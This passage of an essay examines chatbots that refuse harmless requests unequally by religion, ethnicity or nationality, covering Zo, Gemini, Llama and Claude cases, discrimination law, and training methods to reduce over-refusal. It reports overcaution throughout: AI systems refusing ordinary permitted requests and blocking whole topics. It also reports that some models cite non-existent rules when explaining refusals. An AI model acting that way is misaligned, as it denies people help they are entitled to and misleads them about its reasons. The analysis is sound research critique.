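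A ratio of 49 isn't absurd, because an antisemitic reply can reach millions of people as a screenshot, while most refusals probably waste only a minute or two of someone's time. But some refusals do much more harm, as when a lonely teenager tells a chatbot about being bullied. Caution is therefore easiest to defend when a request is likely to produce something harmful, and hard to justify when someone asks where a place is.

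Treating messages about Muslims with extra suspicion also penalizes harmless users for what trolls do. Quartz argues that Zo's block on any mention of Islam might have kept out some trolls until they found a way around it, but it also shut out some 1.8 billion Muslims.

### Unequal refusal as a harm

Critics of unequal refusal mostly call it a quality-of-service harm, but the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues includes several more specific harms that a refusal might cause.

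| Harm | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Increased labour | Some people have to work harder for the same result | A nurse rewords her job application to avoid the word "Iran" |
| Alienation | A system ignores how someone's group matters to their situation | Zo brushes off a user who is bullied for being Muslim |
| Erasure | People or things associated with a group are systematically absent | Gemini says where Israel is but not where Palestine is |
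| Opportunity loss | Some people get less access to housing, work or services | Llama 3.1 refuses more questions about housing and work when they concern North Koreans |
| Political harm | People lose political influence, for example through censorship | A model won't write a flyer against a king |

Alienation describes Zo's behaviour particularly well. This harm, as defined in research on software that labels images, is especially likely when a system fails to recognise an injustice that a group has suffered. Zo sympathised with a bullied user until the user explained that the bullying was about religion.

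Some of the other examples need more evidence. One unanswered question about Palestine is erasure only if it is part of a pattern. Llama 3.1's refusals happened in an experiment, and they would cause a loss of opportunity only if people relied on the model for decisions or advice about real tenants and workers.

Researchers disagree about whether refusals also do representational harm. Kashif and colleagues classify unequal refusal as a quality-of-service and allocative harm, meaning that it distributes help unfairly. They don't classify it as representational, because the harm lies in answers the model never wrote. This is right for a bare "I can't assist with that request", which describes no one, but wrong for Llama 2's refusal to suggest activities for Mohammed's children, because the model gave violence as its reason.

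However, a refusal isn't always worse service. Chehbouni and colleagues also had Llama 2 complete a sentence about which party someone supports. The model answered that John supported the Democrats, but when the name was DeAngelo, it replied that it couldn't promote political parties. Nothing in the sentence revealed either man's politics, so the refusal was arguably the better reply, despite its odd explanation. Although the model was inconsistent, a user who asked about DeAngelo missed out only on a made-up answer.

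### Who loses an answer?

The evidence for the argument about unequal service is also incomplete, because most studies vary the group that a request mentions, then draw conclusions about users who belong to that group. How much those users lose depends on who sends such requests, which no published study appears to have measured. Quartz argues, probably correctly but without data, that teenagers, Zo's intended users, are far more likely than trolls to mention a bar mitzvah.

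Even good data could be easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them Muslim, and refuses every message that mentions Islam. The figures below are invented.

| | Muslim users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 20 | 980 |
| Messages about Islam per user each month | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total answers lost each month | 200 | 490 |

The average Muslim user loses 20 times as many answers as the average non-Muslim user. Non-Muslims still account for 71% of all lost answers, so a company could truthfully report that its filter mostly affects them. For fairness, the loss per person matters more, because it measures how much worse the filter makes the service for a member of each group.

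Chatbots can also respond to the user's own identity. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested ChatGPT with users who supported different American football teams. Fans of some teams, including the Los Angeles Chargers, got consistently more refusals. ChatGPT also treated fans as more conservative if their team's supporters tended to be conservative. The result suggests that a passing remark about oneself can affect what a chatbot refuses. A Muslim user could therefore face more refusals by asking about Islam more often, and also by mentioning being Muslim while asking about something else.

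### The case for free expression

The Oversight Board is concerned with anyone's right to seek, receive and share information, so its argument doesn't depend on which group loses most. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right, and the UN committee that interprets the treaty considers political expression especially important. The Board argues that a model that refuses to criticise a foreign ruler can extend that ruler's censorship to countries where criticism is legal. Its example is a group in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. It also points out that many companies build products on the same few models, so one model's refusals can affect many products.

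This approach can detect a problem that a test for equal treatment would miss. GPT-5.2 treated restrictive and permissive governments almost alike, but it refused nearly a quarter of requests for ordinary political criticism.

One objection is that human rights treaties mostly protect people against the state, not against companies, as Hacker and colleagues note. The Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibility to respect these rights but aren't legally binding. ECNL (2025), a European non-profit legal group, still prefers human rights to companies' own ethical policies, which it considers inconsistent and voluntary. A shared standard would at least let users judge every company the same way, even if nobody could enforce it.

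If a chatbot won't write a flyer, protesters can still write one themselves, so its refusal is much milder than a law that sends them to prison. The Board's concern becomes more serious as people rely more on AI to write and find information, particularly if the leading models all avoid the same rulers.

Free expression is also a weak argument for answering hateful requests. European human rights law doesn't protect hate speech, and the Board itself says platforms should remove posts that incite violence. The Board's position mainly supports answering political requests, and it gives less guidance on jokes about religion or users who want sympathy.

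### Five questions about a refusal

Each position identifies something that a fair judgement should take into account. Five questions bring these points together:

1. Is the request harmless? If a reasonable answer would be abusive or dangerous, the chatbot should refuse it, whichever group it concerns.
2. Does the chatbot answer the paired request? If it refuses both, the problem is over-refusal in general, though refusing every religious question can still burden religious users more.
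3. Does a real difference in risk explain the gap? The company needs evidence about this kind of request. Evidence that trolls often mention the group isn't enough.
4. Who bears the loss? A refusal matters more if it falls repeatedly on the same people, or if they badly need the answer.
5. Was a narrower measure available? A company shouldn't block a whole subject if it could block only the dangerous requests or add a warning.

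A refusal is unfair if the request is harmless, the chatbot answers the same request about another religion or region, and the company could have managed any extra risk with something less drastic than a refusal. The answer to the fourth question usually determines how serious the failure is. It can also change the verdict in a close case, since a company should accept more risk before refusing someone in distress than before refusing a joke.

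The third question is the most open to dispute. A company could say that requests about Jews lead to abuse more often than requests about Methodists, and it might be right. That would justify checking ambiguous requests about Jews more carefully, but not refusing to explain what Passover is, because that question carries almost no risk.

### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four refusals.

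| Refused request | Harmless? | Pair answered? | Explained by risk? | Who loses? | Narrower measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zo: "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" | Yes | Yes, without the mention of religion | No | The bullied user | Yes |
| Gemini: "where is Palestine?" | Yes | Yes, about Israel | No | Anyone who asks, perhaps Palestinians most | Yes |
| A hateful report about Jews | No | Sometimes | Not needed | Someone who wants hateful material | Not needed |
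| A flyer against Thailand's king, requested in Australia | Yes | Yes, about Britain's king | Mostly not | Critics of the Thai monarchy | Yes |

Zo's reply is the clearest fairness failure. Zo answered the same complaint about bullying kindly when the user didn't mention being Muslim, though the reporter didn't compare religions. Microsoft wanted to protect Zo from exploitation, but a troll would gain little from a kind reply to that complaint.

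Microsoft did face a difficult technical problem. Quartz acknowledges that even people can struggle to tell a friendly "We're all Jews here" from a hostile "They're all Jews here". But the company could have helped a bullied user without solving this problem, by writing a sympathetic reply to messages about bullying, as it had for depression, and giving that reply priority over the block on religion.

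Other companies were already using narrower defences against trolls. Pandorabots required a person to approve anything a chatbot learned from one user before the chatbot could use it with others, which mainly prevents a repeat of Tay. Automat, which made chatbots for businesses, trained models to distinguish trolls from customers with an angry but genuine complaint. This is closer to what Zo needed, because the response depends on whether the user is being abusive, not on the subject.

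Gemini could have said where the West Bank and Gaza are and added a sentence about the dispute over Palestine's borders and status. Google's best defence for Gemini is that this dispute could make a short answer misleading, but Israel's borders are also in dispute, and Gemini said where Israel was. A temporary block on questions about casualties would have been much easier to justify, because those figures change daily and a chatbot can easily get them wrong.

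Gemini can answer where Israel is, but it directs people who ask where Palestine is to Google Search. This difference in treatment is unfair, even though each person loses little by being sent to a search engine. It may bother a Palestinian user much more than someone doing a geography quiz, because the chatbot appears to take a side.

The first question is enough to judge the hateful request. In the test by Khorramrouz and Levy, Llama 3.1 70B was right to refuse to write the report blaming Jews for global conflicts. But it wrote the same report about Taoists, so its developer should make it refuse both requests. This inconsistency may extend beyond religions. Ta, Zeng and Li compared six chatbots in *Governance of discriminatory content in conversational AIs* and found that their readiness to refuse discriminatory content varied significantly by system, language and topic.

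But a request that mentions the same slander can be harmless. A teacher might ask why people blame Jews for wars and how to answer the claim in class. A chatbot that refuses the teacher leaves the slander unanswered, so the company should distinguish requests to promote hatred from requests to explain it.

The flyer is the most difficult case. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a flyer against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand but wrote all five against King Charles. Thailand's lèse-majesté laws make such a flyer dangerous for someone in Thailand, but the Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia. A protester in Australia might still worry about relatives in Thailand or a future visit, but a warning would let them decide whether to take the risk.

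A company that fears breaking Thai law itself could refuse only users in Thailand instead of everyone. The Board notes that social media companies have used this method to keep material available elsewhere. However, the method still helps enforce a law that the Board considers incompatible with human rights.

The refusal protects a ruler, so a company can't defend it as protecting Thai people from abuse. Whether it is unfair to Thais depends again on who sends the requests. If the senders are mostly Thai exiles, the chatbot gives Thais worse service than British republicans who want a flyer against their own king. If the senders come from many countries, the refusal is mainly a restriction on expression. In either case, the refusal is hard to defend for users in Australia.

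### What discrimination law says

A refusal can be unfair without being illegal. Discrimination law generally protects people from worse treatment, so a chatbot that avoids a topic may not break the law unless doing so puts particular people at a disadvantage.

In the UK, the *Equality Act 2010* bans discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, even if the service is free. Refusing someone the service or offering it on worse terms can count as discrimination. The Act covers religion, lack of religion, and race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. Jews and Sikhs count as both ethnic and religious groups, according to the *Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers* (2020). In principle, the Act could apply to a free chatbot that gave Muslims or Iranians worse service.

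Someone outside the avoided group may also have a discrimination claim. The Which? consumer guide *Equality Act 2010* gives the example of a nightclub that turns away white men because they are with Black men. If a chatbot refused to help a woman write a speech for her Muslim husband's birthday, she might make a similar argument. A Danish baker who wants an Iranian recipe would have a weaker case, because she has no connection to an Iranian person.

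The UK's ban on harassment by service providers doesn't cover religion or belief, according to the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*. A Muslim user who received an insulting refusal might therefore have to argue that the refusal was discrimination. A Jewish or Sikh user could also try to show that such a refusal was racial harassment.

European Union law on services protects ethnic origin but not religion. The text of the Racial Equality Directive on EUR-Lex covers access to goods and services but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The directive that covers religion applies only to employment (Xenidis, 2024). A chatbot could therefore break EU-wide rules by serving Arabs worse, but might not by serving Muslims worse. Some member states, including Germany, have extended the EU rules in their own laws.

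Religion, ethnicity and nationality are hard to separate in practice. Victims of religious discrimination may want to link their case to race because EU law protects race more broadly, according to *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority* in the Handbook on European non-discrimination law. A company could also use nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity or religion, a problem that *Links between migration and discrimination* (2009) examines. In 2008, the European Commission proposed extending protection for religion to services, but member states have blocked the plan since. The Commission kept it on its agenda in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission keeps ‘anti-discrimination’ directive on agenda*.

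EU law also distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Hacker and colleagues explain that direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected trait, is illegal with only narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination is when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend such a rule if the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means, a test that resembles asking whether a narrower measure was available. The company's intent makes no difference, so it could not defend itself by saying that the model learned the behaviour by itself.

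The EU's highest court has allowed someone outside the affected group to rely on the Racial Equality Directive. In a case decided in 2015, a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained that a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court ruled that the directive applied, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company could justify the practice. A non-Muslim who lost answers because a chatbot blocked Arabic names might use similar reasoning, although blocking names in a chatbot is very different from placing electricity meters out of reach.

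In the United States, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels and restaurants. It may not apply to chatbots. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia rejected a Muslim user's claim against AOL over abuse in its chat rooms, partly because it interpreted Title II as covering only physical places. Some states have broader laws.

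An American company might also argue that its chatbot's replies are its own speech. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court ruled that freedom of speech allowed a web designer to refuse to make websites for same-sex weddings. Konnoth (2024) writes in *Discrimination Denials* that the Court also appeared to say the refusal wasn't anti-gay discrimination. A designer's custom work differs from an automatic reply to millions of people, so it is unclear whether the ruling would help a chatbot company.

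No court or regulator in the UK, the EU or the US appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's refusal to discuss a religion or nationality is illegal discrimination. In 2024 Hacker and colleagues found hardly any case law on discrimination by any kind of AI. Authorities have challenged other algorithms. In 2022, for example, the US government sued Meta over how it showed housing advertisements to people of different races, and could point to the users who saw different advertisements. Someone who sued over a chatbot's refusals would need similar evidence about users, which most studies of refusal don't provide.

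## How can developers reduce unequal avoidance without letting abuse through?

Developers can reduce unequal avoidance mainly by making filters and models better at distinguishing harmless requests from hostile ones. In two sets of experiments from 2026, new training methods more than halved some models' refusals of harmless prompts and raised the rate of harmful answers by at most eight percentage points. But the models were small, and the results are averages over many subjects, so a model could improve overall and still refuse more questions about Islam than about Christianity.

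### Pairing harmless and hostile examples

If the word "gay" appears mostly in insults in a classifier's training data, developers need to add ordinary uses of it, which is why Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages to theirs. A more thorough method is to use the same sentences for every group. The developer takes "I'm proud to be Jewish", makes copies about Muslims, Sikhs and Methodists, and labels them all harmless, then copies a hostile sentence in the same way and labels every version abusive. The group's name no longer helps to predict the label, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence.

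*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes how to do this with real posts. The researchers listed Dutch words for social groups and found 2,649 posts containing at least one. They then swapped the words in three ways, including by hand and with a language model, and used the new sentences for further training. The main drawback is that the results need checking, since a slander about one group may make no sense about another.

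Adding harmless examples has worked less reliably for language models. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei trained three small models in three ways. Ordinary safety training combined general instructions with 1,000 harmful requests and refusals. A second version added harmless prompts that look dangerous. A third added a stage before safety training that pushed the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts further apart, so that learning to refuse harmful prompts should affect its responses to harmless ones less.

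The table shows what share of 1,319 harmless prompts written to look unsafe each model refused, and how often it gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmless examples added | 31% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extra stage | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 66% | 5% |
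| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless examples added | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Extra stage | 29% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless examples added | 41% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extra stage | 15% | 9% |

Adding harmless examples clearly helped only one of the three models. The extra stage helped all three and also made the smallest one safer. However, Llama 3 8B's score on one test of general knowledge fell from 45% to 39%, and a judging model slightly preferred the answers the two larger models gave after ordinary training. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed indirect ones.

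### Training on reasons instead of apologies

Developers can also change the refusals they train on. Most sample refusals begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* removed the stock sentence and kept the reason. A model trained this way might respond to a question about blowing up a house by explaining that it is illegal and could kill people.

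With the usual refusals, Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer 61% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* properly, counting partial refusals and overly cautious replies as failures. With reasons alone, its failure rate fell to 29%, and a Mistral model's fell from 51% to 25%. When the reasons named the specific act, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal", the rates fell further, to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

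The change also made the models slightly less safe. On one set of malicious requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 6% for the Mistral model. With the more specific reasons, it rose to 5% and 8%. On four harder tests, which included attempts to trick the models, training on reasons alone barely changed average compliance. A company would have to decide whether answering 32 more of every hundred harmless prompts is worth complying with perhaps four more of every hundred malicious ones. That might be acceptable for requests to write an insult, but not for requests to help build a weapon.

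Naming the act being refused could be particularly useful for religion. Refusing with "I can't discuss this topic" may teach a model that Islam is the problem, while "I won't write insults about Muslims" makes it clear that the problem is the insult. This is only a reasonable guess, because the researchers didn't test it with groups.

Developers can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals without retraining the model. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method compares the model's candidates with and without an instruction to be extremely safe, then makes refusal words more or less likely. Across five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless queries by 10.35% on average, and refusals of malicious queries rose by 0.13%. The improvement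 is smaller than in the best training experiments, and the extra comparison probably means each reply takes more computation.

### Judging the whole message

A filter that looks at the whole message can let through a Muslim user's message about being bullied and still block one that insults Muslims. Xu and colleagues' early chatbot changed the subject about a third as often when it filtered messages for offensiveness instead of topic. Language models can also assess what a user might mean before answering.

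Having a model reason before it answers doesn't always help. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that a model's written reasoning often just confirms a decision to refuse. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, which rarely explored a dangerous interpretation. When the models did explore one, their final answers tended to become more harmful. Kim and Kumar then trained a small model with two opposing rewards, one for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning and one for giving a safe answer. They report that it balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size.

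However, the model's reasoning can itself contain harmful material. In one example, the model works through the steps of a blackmail scheme before declining to help. A company that used this method would have to hide the reasoning from users.

Another approach is to have the model's answer describe the request's possible meanings. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 16,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, most of them with sample answers for training. The answers acknowledge that the request could be safe or unsafe, help with the safe version, and advise caution about the unsafe one. Training on them substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making models less safe overall. But this style would suit a question about chemicals better than one about Ramadan, because a Muslim who asks about fasting and gets a paragraph on possible misuse has been partly refused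 and probably insulted.

OpenAI has moved from judging the request to judging the reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe replies by severity and rewards any help the model can safely give. GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and much more helpful. This approach would suit the teacher who wants to discuss the slander that Jews cause wars, because a reply that explains and rebuts it is safe even though the request contains a hateful claim. It also produces more partial answers, so a company that uses it should check whether some religions get more of them than others.

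### Giving several sourced views

Companies often avoid disputed questions because any answer could seem to take a side. A chatbot could instead describe the main positions and say who holds them. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) discusses an earlier system that retrieves different perspectives from a knowledge base and follows Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2018, Microsoft's Bing added a special display for questions with several answers.

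Sources make such an answer easier to check, and they would have helped with Bard's outdated casualty figures for Gaza. But someone still has to choose the sources and decide which views to include. Some questions have a correct answer, and presenting Holocaust denial as one of several views would be worse than refusing. The descriptions of these systems also don't establish that they reduce unequal refusal.

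A balanced answer can also fail to do what the user asked. The Oversight Board counted replies that gave both sides of a yes-or-no question as refusals. That is fair when the user wants a verdict, but a reply that gives both sides should not count as a refusal when the user asks why Jerusalem's status is disputed.

The balance may also change with the language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined how 11 models made the case for and against political positions, and found that the language of the question changed each model's neutral point. Language accounted for 11.4% of the variation in answers about democracy but only 2.8% in answers about renewable energy. A company therefore can't correct the problem with one adjustment for each language and has to test each topic separately. Ten samples per topic in each language weren't enough for a reliable result.

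### Letting users adjust the filter

People disagree about what is offensive, so a company could let users set part of the filter themselves. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Recourse for Reclamation* with 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind, and analysed results from the 27 who passed an attention check. Each volunteer had two chats about identity with the language model Chinchilla, while Perspective API scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be toxic.

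In one chat, a fixed filter blocked every reply that scored 0.35 or more and replaced it with "I don't know." In the other, the filter automatically blocked only replies that scored 0.7 or more. For scores from 0.35 up to 0.7, it showed users which phrases had triggered it and asked whether they wanted to see the reply. If they said yes, it asked how to treat similar replies in future.

Users chose to see the blocked reply every time. The adjustable filter triggered 2.4 times per chat on average, compared with 4.8 for the fixed filter. Part of this reduction was automatic, because the adjustable filter ignored phrases a user had already approved. Average usability rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

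But users felt less able to change the chatbot's replies when they had the adjustable filter. Chien and colleagues suggest that the controls may have raised expectations that the chatbot then failed to meet. The controls affected only the filter, so they couldn't help when Chinchilla itself refused to engage. They wouldn't help someone whose chatbot had learned during training to avoid Islam, either.

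One volunteer said the chatbot answered "I don't know" to so many questions about race and LGBT rights that they mostly talked about class instead. But the study didn't ask about the volunteers' backgrounds, so it can't show whether adjustable filters help the groups that filters block most. The volunteers also came from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the social effects of technology, so they may have been unusually willing to adjust settings.

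Two details of the design make the results harder to interpret. The fixed filter scored whole replies, while the adjustable one scored phrases of two or three words, so the filters differed in more than user control. The researchers report that users chose to adjust the filter for future messages 68% of the time. But the on-screen question was whether to "filter responses like this in the future", so some who answered yes may have wanted more filtering.

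The upper limit is meant to stop users from switching off protection altogether, but it is imperfect. Perspective API estimates how likely a reply is to be offensive, not how offensive it is, so a vicious reply with a middling score could fall in the adjustable range. Even when the filter works well, blocked users have to correct it themselves, so people who often write about their religion would have to do this more.

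### Must fewer refusals mean more harm?

Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it followed harmful ones. The correlation was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If models could be safe only by over-refusing, those that refused more harmless prompts should have followed fewer harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and followed 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and followed 11.7% of harmful ones.

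The near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata. The paper's table lists 22 models, one more than the paper counts. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.38, meaning that stricter models tended to follow fewer harmful prompts. A correlation this strong would still occur by chance about 9% of the time if there were no real relationship, so the evidence is inconclusive. The two judging models also often disagreed about what counted as harmful compliance, which could hide a real relationship.

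Even a correlation of zero across models wouldn't show what happens when a developer changes one model. Suppose model A refuses 4% of harmless requests and model B refuses 20%, and both follow 2% of harmful ones. If B's developer simply made it less likely to refuse any request, B might refuse 10% of harmless requests and follow 6% of harmful ones, even though comparing A and B suggests that the two rates are unrelated.

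*Discern Truth from Falsehood* followed individual models through safety training. As training continued, the models refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless prompts that resembled them. Making a model generally stricter or looser therefore involves a trade-off. Developers can avoid this trade-off by improving the model's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, as happened with the smallest Qwen model, whose over-refusals and unsafe replies both fell.

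Some models rarely refuse harmless questions and also rarely let abuse through, so a company whose chatbot refuses many harmless questions about Judaism can't assume that those refusals are necessary to stop antisemitism.

Developers may also be able to remove some refusals without making a model less safe. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, removed a Chinese model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, and the model remained safe on a standard test of harmful requests.

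### What companies promise

Companies' published commitments are mostly broad. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", and the Oversight Board found that Claude models tended to give facts or several perspectives when asked for political opinions. xAI aims to "maximize" users' control, and its Grok 4 Fast model almost never declined to give an opinion. Google hasn't announced an effort like Anthropic's for Gemini, though its AI Principles refer to human rights. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude did too.

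Anthropic's aim of having Claude treat religious and secular viewpoints with equal depth is just as broad, and Wingate and colleagues found little else on religion in Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules. Even if these commitments are read as covering protected groups and disputed places too, users can't tell from them whether a chatbot should say where Palestine is, or whether it may joke about one religion and not another. A general commitment to balance also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more requests to criticise restrictive governments than requests to criticise permissive ones.

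Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws, but the Board found it unclear how the companies handle national laws that conflict with international human rights standards.

### Notice, disclosure and refusal rates by group

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure affects an answer, and to identify the country and the restriction. Companies should also publish how they respond to government requests, and have a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. The Board recommends due diligence at each stage, from the choice of training data to the filters in the finished product, to find and correct restrictions that a model has picked up unintentionally. Companies should also explain to the businesses and governments that build on their models how they approach these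 restrictions.

On the Board's recommendation, Meta began telling users in 2024 when it had removed a post because of a government request, and it published evidence that the notices were reaching people. Google could easily have added a similar notice to Bard, because it knew it had restricted questions about the war in Gaza.

Explaining a refusal is harder when it comes from training, because the company may not know the cause. If the company asks the model, the explanation may cite a rule that doesn't exist, as happened with some models in the Board's tests. Notices should come from the part of the system that blocked the message, and the company should tell users when it doesn't know the cause. Very detailed notices would help trolls, who worked hard to learn Zo's triggers. Naming the subject or the law would tell most users enough without revealing the exact trigger words.

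Notices help individual users, but they can't show that a chatbot refuses questions about one group more often than questions about another. To show that, companies would have to report refusal rates for each group, as Kashif and colleagues recommend. They would need enough matching prompts about each group. They would also have to publish the prompts, because otherwise a company could get an equal score by choosing questions that its chatbot never refuses. Publishing all of them would make it easy to train a model to pass, so an outside auditor could keep some secret.

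Al Hasan and Biswas also want over-refusal and harmful compliance reported together for each group. Otherwise, a company could lower its over-refusal rate for one group by letting through more abuse of that group. Overall averages can hide higher rates of harmful compliance for particular groups. Airavata, for example, complied with 4.2% of hateful prompts overall, but 9% of those about people with mental disabilities.
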